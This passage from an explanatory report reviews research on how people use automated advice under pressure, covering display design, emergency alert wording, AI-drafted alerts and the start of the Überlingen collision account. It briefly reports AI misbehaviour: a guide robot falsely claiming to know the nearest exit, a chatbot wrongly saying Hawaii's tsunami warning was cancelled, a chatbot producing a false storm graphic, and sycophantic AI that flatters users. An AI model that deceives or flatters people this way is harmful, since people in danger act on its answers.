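Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may matter more when people have other tasks to attend to. In the experiments where graded alarms did help, participants also had to do a second task by hand. The vehicle experiment can be used to illustrate why this could matter. In every 100 missions, 50 had the "highly confident" label and included 5 errors, and 50 had the "somewhat confident" label and included 20 errors. Suppose an operator has time to check only 50 recommendations, and a check always reveals an error. She will catch 20 of the 25 errors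 if she checks the "somewhat confident" recommendations, but only about 12 or 13 if she has no labels and checks 50 at random. If she has time to check all 100, she will catch every error with or without labels.

The students were closer to that last case. They had up to 25 seconds per mission, used less than half of it on average, and had nothing else to do. They also had better evidence than the labels. They chose the right vehicle on about 82% of "somewhat confident" missions, although the advice was right on only 60% of them.

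Another plausible explanation is the accuracy of the low-confidence advice. In the icing simulator, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice without checking anything. The same habit would have been a mistake in the vehicle experiment, where most low-confidence advice was right. The pilots also had to fly an aircraft, so the two experiments differ in both respects and can't show which explanation is correct. An experiment could test each explanation by varying the second task and the accuracy of low-confidence advice independently.

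A confidence display also depends on the machine reporting low confidence when its advice is likely to be wrong, but a flood forecast based on a stuck gauge could be labelled with high confidence. The students rejected only 64% of bad advice labelled "highly confident", so the display could make the forecast's error harder to catch.

### Showing how the machine reached its answer

A transparent display lets the user check the advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people did a similar vehicle task. They chose between two vehicles by comparing their speed, fuel use and ease of detection, some of which mattered more than others on each mission. Thunderstorms and other hazards on a vehicle's route could change its scores. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles, but it sometimes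 left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

All participants saw the aid's final scores. Half also saw which hazards the aid had included and how much each had changed the score. If the aid had overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph, and participants could notice the omission by comparing the graph with the map. The aid was 90% reliable for half of the participants and 65% reliable for the others.

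People with the more detailed display responded correctly to 94% of good recommendations, compared with 88% for people with the simpler one. A response counted as correct only if the person accepted the recommendation and also correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate, so part of the gain may come from noticing errors that didn't make the recommendation wrong. The improvement was mostly among people with the less reliable aid, who with the simpler display handled good advice worse than people with the more reliable aid did.

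The detailed display did not help people reject bad advice. With the 90% reliable aid, they rejected 65% of it, compared with 67% with the simpler display. People with the detailed display and the less reliable aid rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people look less carefully at the details when a machine is usually right, but did not record where participants looked.

People made correct decisions faster with the detailed display, even though it showed more information, averaging 13.5 seconds against 18.0 with the simpler one. The researchers attribute this partly to their use of graphs and symbols, since earlier studies that used text found no time saving. The display also did some of the arithmetic for the user. The extra speed probably did not come from checking the advice less, because people rejected at least as much bad advice as they did with the simpler display.

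Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when each student used both a basic and a detailed display. The detailed display raised acceptance of good advice from about 86% to 91% and cut the time students took to decide correctly from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds. Rejection of bad advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%.

Signal detection theory can help explain why only one of the two improved. It separates how well people tell good advice from bad, called d′, from their general readiness to agree, called c, which is lower when people agree more readily. If Φ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point:

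share of good advice accepted = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of bad advice rejected = Φ(d′/2 + c)

The detailed display made users better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but it also made them more inclined to accept advice of either kind (c fell from −0.25 to −0.39). Both changes raised acceptance of good advice, but their effects on rejection of bad advice nearly cancelled out. If c had stayed at −0.25, the formula implies that rejection of bad advice would have risen by about five percentage points. This estimate is approximate because it applies the formula to averages.

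Before the main task, the same students practised without any aid and were right 82–84% of the time, taking about 14 seconds. With the basic display they were right on about 82.5% of missions, so the aid saved them time without making them more accurate. With the detailed display they were right on about 86.5%. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the aid, because the students had less experience during practice.

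Other evidence on transparency is mostly favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft on transparency and time pressure, in which people also used advice better, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. They also cite studies of experts in nuclear plant control and other fields that generally found benefits. But in an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, a more transparent display made people worse at telling good advice from bad and more likely to accept the bad.

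The vehicle task also gave people a map that always showed the true hazards, so they could check the aid's advice against accurate information. In a real storm, the information people use to check the advice might contain the same errors.

### Describing the problem or recommending an action

A status display shows what is wrong and leaves the response to the user, while a command display recommends what to do. For example, a status display might show a pilot that there is ice on the tail, and a command display might show how to move the controls.

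Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status and command displays in simulated icing encounters. Nine pilots had a status display, nine a command display and nine neither. Bragg and colleagues report that each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

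Displays that diagnosed the icing and displays that told pilots what to do both helped pilots handle the ice when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and with kinds of icing they didn't know well. A plausible reason command displays did more harm is that a pilot may follow a command without ever making a diagnosis, whereas a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can still compare that diagnosis with how the aircraft feels.

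Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues recommend command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, but prefer status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

The second position is easier to defend, because a pilot with two seconds may not be able to turn a correct diagnosis into a response. Let r be the aid's reliability, G the extra benefit of a command over a status display when the aid is right, and D the extra harm when it is wrong. The command display is better if:

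rG > (1 − r)D

If a system's commands are right 70% of the time, giving them is worthwhile only if a wrong command does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 95% reliability, a wrong command can do up to 19 times as much harm. Correct commands help more in urgent situations because the user has less time to work out a response. Wrong commands do more harm when the action is irreversible.

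A command may also affect what people do afterwards. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of them titled masters. At critical moments, an AI showed players the best move in some games and only marked the moment as important in others.

Players who saw the best move usually did better on that move, but once the help stopped they made more mistakes and took longer. A marker that didn't recommend a move improved the immediate move less, but players thought more carefully and also played better afterwards. The marker gave experts over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, but it helped novices less.

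The AI's moves were highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how players would respond to bad advice. It does suggest a drawback that single-decision experiments miss. A fire commander who follows a correct recommendation to send a crew upstairs will soon have to decide when to bring them down, and by then the system may have lost its cameras. Working out the first decision herself could help her make the second.

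### Explanations that people can check

A system can also explain its advice in words or numbers. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on such explanations and reports very mixed results. Explanations improved decisions in some studies and made no difference in others. In a third group, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with an explanation, apparently because the mere presence of an explanation increased their trust. The guide robot that falsely claimed to know the closest exit had a similar effect.

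An explanation helps a hurried user most when checking it takes less time than solving the problem. The AI in the experiment with imaginary aliens gave explanations of this kind. In one puzzle, an alien had brain fog, migraine and three other symptoms, and the AI recommended tranquilizers, giving low blood pressure as the reason. One of the rules on the screen was that brain fog led to low blood pressure, so a participant could confirm the reason without working through every medicine.

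A true reason can support inferior advice. Under the same rules, vitamins would also have treated this alien, but for fewer of its symptoms. If the AI had recommended vitamins and given a true reason, the participant could have confirmed the reason and still chosen the worse medicine. Swaroop and colleagues included such recommendations because they expected people to accept them more readily than plainly wrong ones. Similarly, if a guidance system indicates that the east stairs are clear, a warden might confirm this and never learn that the west stairs are also clear and much closer.

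Some explanations give people no way to check the advice. In one experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of faces with an AI verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Participants could also see a similarity score, with any pair above 60% labelled a match. The score showed how close the verdict was to the threshold but not which features had produced it. Seeing the score did not improve performance. The researchers also cite a study by Boyd and colleagues of synthetic faces, in which an AI's verdict helped people but maps of the important facial regions did not.

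When participants had to ask for the score, they asked for it on 12% of pairs where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when it was making a mistake. But after asking, they followed its verdict less even when it was right, and their accuracy on those pairs fell.

Deadlines leave less time to check advice. In the hotel review experiment, hurried workers who saw explanations made worse use of both good and bad advice, even though the explanations were just highlighted words in the review, which should have been quick to read. An explanation that helps people in a calm office may therefore fail in an emergency.

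### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also add friction, a step that slows people down before they accept advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced what they called cognitive forcing functions. One has people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Another hides the advice until they ask for it.

An experiment on food choices tested several designs, including one that hid advice until people asked for it, and found that they reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues point out that the study combined the results for several designs, so it can't show whether hiding the advice was enough by itself. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

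Shaw gives similar advice to everyday chatbot users in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026). He recommends in the interview that people who want to protect their skills form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge or refine it.

In the experiment with aliens, people under time pressure who had to answer before seeing the advice accepted less bad advice than those who saw it from the start, but took 14 seconds longer per alien patient. Over 100 patients, they would accept about six fewer bad recommendations and work about 23 minutes longer.

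#### Advice on request

Kokje and colleagues tested two kinds of friction in a face-matching task. There was no time limit, and the faces stayed on the screen until people decided. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment, the AI's verdict appeared automatically in half the trials, and the 80 participants had to press a key to see it in the other half.

People asked for the AI's advice on only 27% of pairs. They tended to follow it more when they asked than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they felt unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its correct answers. Having to ask made people significantly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant on its own. Total accuracy did not change reliably.

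#### Advice only after a disagreement

In another experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it was different. The researchers report that people followed this delayed advice less often than advice they saw with the faces, and that delay can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

That comparison is misleading, because people saw the delayed advice only when they already disagreed with it. With advice shown from the start, many of the cases counted as following it were ones in which they would have given the same answer anyway. The published figures allow a fairer comparison of how often people ended up with the right answer:

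| | AI right | AI wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89% | 74% | 88% |
| AI's verdict shown with the faces | 94% | 72% | 92% |
| AI's verdict shown only after a disagreement | 96% | 62% | 93% |

On this measure, delayed advice influenced people more than immediate advice did. With it, they were slightly more accurate when the AI was right and clearly less accurate when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that total agreement with the AI was higher in the delayed condition. They attribute the poor result on wrong advice to pairs on which the person and the AI made the same mistake, since these never triggered a warning. But those pairs account for only 26 of the 38 errors per 100 wrong AI verdicts. In the other 12, people had given the right answer and then changed it.

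Each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, a message that appears only when the AI disagrees may attract more attention than one that is always there. Delay doesn't necessarily make people rely less on a machine.

#### Advice only when the machine is likely to help

A system could also withhold weak advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted reoffending better when they saw recommendations only where the AI was more likely to be right than they were. Having less advice to read could also save time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines whether withholding some advice reduces mental effort and makes people more receptive to the rest.

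Greater receptiveness can also do harm if some of the remaining advice is wrong. In the untimed version of the alien experiment, people who saw advice on only some patients accepted bad advice shown at the start more often than people who always saw advice. Swaroop and colleagues call this the scarcity effect. It disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because hurried people were already accepting so much advice. In an emergency, people may also take missing advice as a sign that all is well, as some do with a silent alarm.

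### Rewards and immediate feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave changed the conditions around the chatbot instead of its display. They asked 450 people to solve the same kind of puzzles with an optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong. For each correct answer, about half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and they learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

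| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, after opening the chatbot | 20% | 42% |
| Right advice followed, after opening the chatbot | 88% | 92% |
| Puzzles solved with the chatbot available | 50% | 63% |
| Puzzle without a chatbot solved | 42% | 64% |

This is one of the few interventions that improved responses to both good and bad advice, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong advice after opening the chatbot.

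The last row suggests that much of the gain came from people solving puzzles better, which would also help them recognise a wrong answer. With rewards and feedback, they did about as well without the chatbot as with it, though this comparison is rough because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot. The same people received both rewards and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

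*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. In an emergency, someone who can say "I don't know" may be more likely to ask for another check.

A dispatcher with a dying patient on the line already has a much stronger incentive to try hard than 20 cents, and the threat of losing money did not consistently help the hotel review workers use advice better. Rewards might help more in routine monitoring, where attention drifts because nothing seems to be happening. Employers can also create bad incentives. If they discipline a dispatcher for missing a cardiac arrest but not for sending an unnecessary ambulance, she has a reason to accept every alert.

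In some emergencies, users get immediate feedback. A pilot who responds to ice can feel within seconds whether the aircraft is recovering, and the pilots with the changing confidence display used this to reverse responses that weren't working. A caller who starts chest compressions may report that the patient is pushing her away. But evacuees often get no feedback, and after a missile strike it comes too late.

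The students in both vehicle experiments also learned after each mission whether the advice had been right. Transparency may therefore be less helpful to people who use the same display but never learn the outcome.

### How the designs compare

The effects are relative to a similar display without the feature, unless the table gives another comparison. A time limit counts as pressure only if it was short enough to hurry people.

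| Design | Effect on bad advice | Effect on good advice | Time cost | Tested under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing confidence display for icing | Less automation bias and fewer stalls | Some pilots rejected good advice whenever confidence was low | Not known | Yes, in a flight simulator |
| "Highly" or "somewhat" confident labels | No overall change | No overall change | None | Not much: 25-second limit, about 11 seconds used |
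| Detailed view of the machine's calculations | Little or no change in the two main experiments | People accepted more of it | Saved 1 to 4.5 seconds per correct decision | Not much in the two main experiments |
| Status display, compared with no aid | Worse than no aid | Better than no aid | User has to choose the response | Yes, in a flight simulator |
| Command display, compared with no aid | Worse than no aid, and worse than a status display | Better than no aid | Saves the step of choosing a response | Yes, in a flight simulator |
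| Explanation in words or numbers | Mixed, and sometimes harmful | Mixed | Time to read and check it | Yes, with poor results in the hotel review task |
| Own answer before advice | Acceptance fell from 59% to 44% | Not reported separately, but average scores were similar | 14 seconds per decision | Yes, with on-screen timers |
| Advice on request | Slightly less harm, but not a reliable difference | Less benefit | Not known | No |
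| Advice only after a disagreement | More harm | Slightly more benefit | A second decision when the AI disagrees | No |
| Rewards and immediate feedback | Rejection rose from 20% to 42% | Acceptance rose from 88% to 92% | Not known | No |

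## How should emergency messages be worded, and does it matter if AI wrote them?

Someone at home who receives an emergency alert may have only the words on their phone to go on, whereas a pilot who doubts a display can check another instrument. American officials can send Wireless Emergency Alerts of up to 360 characters to phones in a chosen area. Within that limit, they have to convince people of the danger and tell them what to do.

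### From receiving a warning to acting on it

Disaster researchers divide the response to a warning into steps, following a 1990 model by Mileti and Sorensen. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) describes how people have to understand the message, believe it, decide that it concerns them and decide what to do. They also look for confirmation, which researchers call milling, for example by phoning a relative, checking the news or seeing whether the neighbours are leaving. Milling protects people from wrong messages, but it uses up time they could have spent escaping.

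In testimony to Congress, Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, listed five elements that every warning should contain: its source, the hazard and its impacts, the place, the time and the action to take. Suppose a river is about to flood part of a town, and the county sends this alert:

> EVAC WARNING: High water Zone 4. Take precautions. Monitor local media.

A complete version might read:

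> Marlow County Sheriff: The Alder River is flooding. Deep, fast water will reach homes between Mill Road and the railway by 9 PM tonight and could trap you inside. LEAVE NOW. Take Hill Road to the shelter at Marlow High School. DO NOT drive or walk through floodwater. If you cannot leave, call 911.

| Element | First alert | Second alert | What it helps people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | The county sheriff | Believe the alert |
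| Hazard and impact | "High water" | Deep, fast water that could trap people | Understand the danger |
| Place | "Zone 4" | Homes between Mill Road and the railway | Decide whether it concerns them |
| Time | Missing | By 9 PM tonight | Decide how soon to act |
| Action | "Take precautions" | Leave by Hill Road for the high school | Act |

The first alert makes people search for more information before they act, because they have to find out which zone they live in and look elsewhere for everything else. Its opening words are also ambiguous. In American wildfire alerts, an "evacuation warning" means people should get ready to leave, and an "evacuation order" means they should leave now. Sutton told Congress that in one of her team's studies, a significant portion of people could not match the two terms to the right actions.

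The short alert would fit within 90 characters, the limit before the Federal Communications Commission raised it to 360. The long one needs about 300 characters. Many agencies still send only 90-character alerts, according to Sutton.

### Do complete alerts work better?

Complete alerts are rare. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found all five elements in only 8.5% of American alerts from 2012 to 2022. Officials left out the source and the time most often. *Disaster warning messages* found that 1.83% of Brazilian civil defence text messages from 2018 to 2023 were complete.

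In *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025), 973 New Yorkers each read one message about a blackout, an infectious disease, a police incident, heavy snow or a chemical release. Some messages followed current practice, with or without all five elements. The others used the Warning Lexicon, the researchers' collection of standard wording for 48 hazards. People who read the Lexicon messages understood them better, believed more strongly that a serious hazard was occurring and felt more able to protect themselves. Lexicon messages also did better in a later experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities.

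The New York results were weaker for the later steps. Sutton's summary lists no differences between the messages in whether people felt the danger applied to them, in their ability to decide or in how much more information they wanted. Some of the advantage could also have come from the advice itself rather than the wording. In the examples for a police incident, one message told people to stay inside and lock their doors, while the other two told them to avoid the area.

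Some elements of an alert may matter more than others. Olson, Walpole and colleagues, in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, asked 579 people in Sacramento about alerts that did or did not name the hazard. Naming it improved understanding and made people think better of the agency. For wildfires, it also made people more confident that they could act when the recommended actions seemed difficult. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, removed one element at a time from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release. How much worse the alert became depended on both the missing element and the hazard, so an agency without room for every element can't use the same ranking for every emergency.

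All of these experiments measured what people said after reading a message. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment during real, potentially threatening weather. Some people received standard warnings, and others received warnings that also described the likely impacts. The impact descriptions did not lead more people to change their behaviour. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event, which suggests that fear of an imminent threat motivated them. Better wording may therefore improve people's understanding of what to do without greatly increasing the number who act.

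Officials also have to word the message announcing that an emergency is over. Sutton contrasts "Shelter in place orders lifted" with a version that tells people a bomb threat is contained, the area is safe and they may return. In an experiment she describes, complete messages like the second reduced people's need to look for information and made it easier to decide what to do. Any follow-up message improved the agency's credibility. A follow-up could also explain that a warning was a false alarm, which tornado forecasters have no regular way of doing.

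### Saying how likely the danger is

FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, advises officials to state what they know and don't know, and to give the likelihood of an uncertain event in simple terms. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiments partly support this advice. Giving students a probability helped when it came with a recommendation, but could discourage them from acting when it came alone.

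This suggests giving both the probability and the advice, along with the reason a modest chance is enough to justify leaving. The flood alert could tell people, "There is a 1 in 5 chance that water will reach these homes tonight. Leave now, because the road will close if it does." However, the students had 60 nights of practice, while a family may receive one such alert in ten years. Experiments with real evacuation alerts are needed to find out whether families also benefit.

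A chatbot can express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, as in the paper's title, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. They still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

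A hedge is most useful when it appears mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and that a hedge makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept an answer. If the chatbot hedges every time, people will reject 16 more right answers and only 4 more wrong ones. If it hedges on 15 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, they will reject 3 more wrong answers and 2 more right ones. A chatbot can hedge this selectively only if it can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

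A general notice about the system is even less selective, because it applies equally to every answer. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested such notices on 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter or agree with users. A basic notice that they were dealing with an AI did not measurably change how people saw it. Notices that disclosed the sycophancy lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on whether the AI's advice influenced people. A notice at the bottom of the screen saying that a chatbot "can make mistakes" may therefore have little effect on someone asking which road to take to escape a fire.

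### Why agencies want AI to draft alerts

Emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), and companies now offer them AI tools that could do better. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) illustrates the problem with a simulated alert about a derailed train. The alert tells people to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place. The paper also points out that during a disaster, staff may have to write 90-character, 360-character, broadcast and social media versions of the same warning. Snair and colleagues seem to be describing a tool they helped to develop, so they have an interest in showing that AI helps, but language models are good at rewriting one text in several formats.

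AI translation can also introduce errors into emergency messages. *AI to the rescue?* (Texas Connect, 2025) describes a chatbot that University of Texas researchers were developing with the city of Austin to give emergency guidance in several languages. It struggled with regional variations and with words that had no English equivalent. An official who can't read Vietnamese wouldn't notice if the Vietnamese version of an alert named the wrong side of the river.

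Bittle writes that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but experts believe that many state and local staff already use it. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle about a case she had heard of from a meteorologist. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of extremely strong wind, to the Alabama coast. The manager published the graphic, but it was wrong. Myers said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in the county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

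The account is second-hand and doesn't show whether the graphic led anyone to make a worse decision. The failure it describes differs from bad drafting because the manager needed a forecast, which requires weather data and a model of the storm, and the chatbot supplied a picture that looked like one. A tool that is good at putting a meteorologist's forecast into plain words may still be unable to forecast the weather.

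### Do people trust a warning less if it comes from AI?

People might distrust a warning because an AI issued it, or because an official agency issued it with an AI's help. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* tested something closer to the first case in two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted them most when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

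Following the more severe warning is sensible when leaving would do little harm and staying could be fatal. It works less well if the AI often exaggerates. Agreement between the AI and the government should reassure people less if the AI took its information from the government's forecast.

In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,500 American adults, reported in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. Everyone saw four real social media posts by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on subjects such as strep throat and melanoma. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had generated or edited the post. As far as the researchers knew, AI had done neither, so any difference in responses came from the label, not the text.

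The labels lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from an average rating of about 6.1. Whether the label read "generated" or "edited" made no significant difference. People who saw a label also remembered less, with 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less knowledge, but participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly, so the loss was only about three percentage points. The labels did not change how often people clicked for more information.

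Hiding the use of AI was riskier for the agency than disclosing it. Another group saw the posts without labels and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI and had decided not to disclose it. Their ratings of the agency's trustworthiness were half a point lower than those of people who had seen a label from the start.

Other research mostly agrees that AI labels lower ratings. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the people and organisations that used it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes a study in which participants, whose average age was about 20, rated identical corporate crisis messages lower when they thought AI had written them.

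Surveys in the United States and Britain seem to show the opposite. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports that people wanted to know when AI had helped to write a crisis message, and that clear disclosure increased trust, especially when the message stressed human oversight. The emphasis on oversight might explain part of the conflict. Long and colleagues cite research in which labels lowered trust mainly because people assumed that AI had done everything, and the effect disappeared when an explanation corrected them. The word "edited" was evidently not enough. If forecasters have in fact checked the message, a line such as "County forecasters checked this message" might do better, and it takes up only about 40 characters.

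Lower ratings don't necessarily mean fewer people will act. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments changed their views by almost 10 points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

An AI label could still slow people down. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news stories with no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed one. Only the detailed label reduced trust, but both labels made people check sources more often. More checking is good when reading news, but with a flash flood alert it means more milling, or seeking confirmation before acting. That delay is harmful if the alert is right but could save lives if it is wrong.

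The quality of a message can also matter more than who wrote it. In February 2025, the Austin researchers ran emergency preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by people and some by AI. The AI-written ads caused more concern and people often found them more credible, while the human-written ads made people feel safer. Texas Connect doesn't mention whether viewers knew who had written each ad. If they didn't, the result fits other studies that *LLM or Human?* cites, in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned who had written them.

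None of this research tested a labelled alert on people in danger, and most of the messages were accurate. *To run or not to run* outlines a more relevant experiment, in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community would see a hurricane alert attributed to an AI or a person, with either the right shelter address or a wrong one. The researchers expected a mistake to reduce trust in an AI more than trust in a person. For now, it seems likely that labelling a message as AI-written reduces trust slightly, and that hiding AI authorship reduces it more if people find out.

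### Asking a chatbot about an emergency

People increasingly ask chatbots the questions that an alert leaves unanswered. On 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes how AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, and many reached millions of views before fact-checkers could respond. According to news reports at the time, Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, also told users that officials had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning when it was still in force. It is unclear whether anyone acted on that answer.

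A false cancellation of a tsunami warning can do more harm than a fake video of a wave, because it might bring people back to the beach, while the video might frighten them into moving uphill unnecessarily. The cancellation also reaches people while they are milling, which is when they have received the official warning and are asking whether it is true.

Questions about live hazards are hard for a chatbot because the right answer depends on the exact place and time. Officials may cancel a warning for one coast and keep it for another, so a chatbot that finds the wrong bulletin can give an answer that is correct only for somewhere else. Stating the source, place and time, as a good alert does, would help here too. An answer such as "At 8:10 PM, the state emergency agency still had a tsunami warning in force for all of Hawaii" lets the user check it against the agency's own page and tell when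 it is out of date, which "The warning has been cancelled" does not. Experiments would need to test whether people notice these details.

Public agencies have begun to offer chatbots. In *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*, LAist covered one from California's state firefighting agency and warned readers in the headline not to ask it about evacuation orders. Experts told LAist that an agency should decide how well a chatbot must perform before choosing a supplier, preferably using benchmarks from an independent group, and should assess the risks before releasing it. Those benchmarks would need to include questions about current fires, because a chatbot that correctly answers questions about clearing brush may still lack current information about road closures.

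Some hikers rely on chatbots before any emergency, when they plan a trip. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes three men who called for help on Mount Shasta in California after bringing too little food and descending in the dark. The men partly blamed planning advice from Google's Gemini. "I think they kind of turned their brains off," said Nick Meyers, who runs the local climbing and avalanche centre. These cases don't show that chatbots have made hiking more dangerous. A teenager rescued in British Columbia after planning a hike with Claude had also used Google Maps and a hiking app, and hikers got lost using those long before chatbots. Meyers's office was having an average year for rescues, and calls to search and rescue teams in Wyoming were down.

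### When clear wording spreads a mistake

Plain, complete wording helps people understand and believe a message, whether or not it is true. When an alert leaves out the time, readers can see that it is missing and know to look for it, but they have no reason to look if an AI has filled in a plausible guess. The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship similarly gained authority when an analyst used AI to put it into the standard format.

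Suppose that 60 out of 100 people follow a clumsy but accurate alert, and 75 would follow a fluent one written by AI. Suppose also that the AI sometimes sends people the wrong way, and that going the wrong way does as much harm as going the right way does good. If e is the share of alerts with this error, the fluent alert is better when:

75(1 − e) − 75e > 60

This holds as long as fewer than 10% of the AI's alerts contain the error. If going the wrong way does five times as much harm, the limit falls to about 3.3%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an error does more damage in a well-written alert, because more people follow it.

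Agencies can get much of the benefit without letting a language model supply any facts. Sutton's alert template has standard wording with blanks for the source, hazard, place, time and action, and free software based on the Warning Lexicon helps officials fill it in. *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels* (Sutton and Kuligowski, 2019) had already provided templates for phone alerts and Twitter messages. A language model could shorten or translate the finished text, but it might change a street name or drop the word "not".

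Someone who checks the draft by reading it through can easily miss a fluently worded mistake, because they will mostly notice whether the text makes sense. It would be safer to compare each place, time and instruction with the forecast or map it came from. For the flood alert, that means checking the area between Mill Road and the railway, 9 PM, Hill Road and the high school. A second person could do this in a minute or so, and a mistake in any of these details could send hundreds of people into floodwater.

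## Do fixed rules and training work better than judgment on the spot?

A second person can check an evacuation alert in about a minute, but two airliners on a collision course may have less time than that, and their crews can't spend much of it deciding whether to trust a machine. Aviation authorities have therefore decided in advance that when the collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent, pilots must obey, even if an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. They made this rule explicit worldwide only after a collision in which one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller.

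### How the system coordinates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. Each aircraft sends radio queries to others nearby and uses the replies to estimate when the two will be closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the timing above 20,000 feet. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, a traffic alert prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, but not to manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb, climb". The crew should respond within five seconds, without asking the controller first.

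If both aircraft have TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), their computers coordinate to select opposite directions. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the computer on the aircraft with the lower digital address selects first. If it selects a climb, it sends "Do Not Climb" to the other aircraft, whose computer then selects a downward command. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

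### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point above southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while guiding a late arrival from a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual conflict warning and the telephones. A German controller who received a warning about the two aircraft called Zurich three times but couldn't get through.

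The FAA's timeline covers the last 50 seconds:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gave a traffic alert in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
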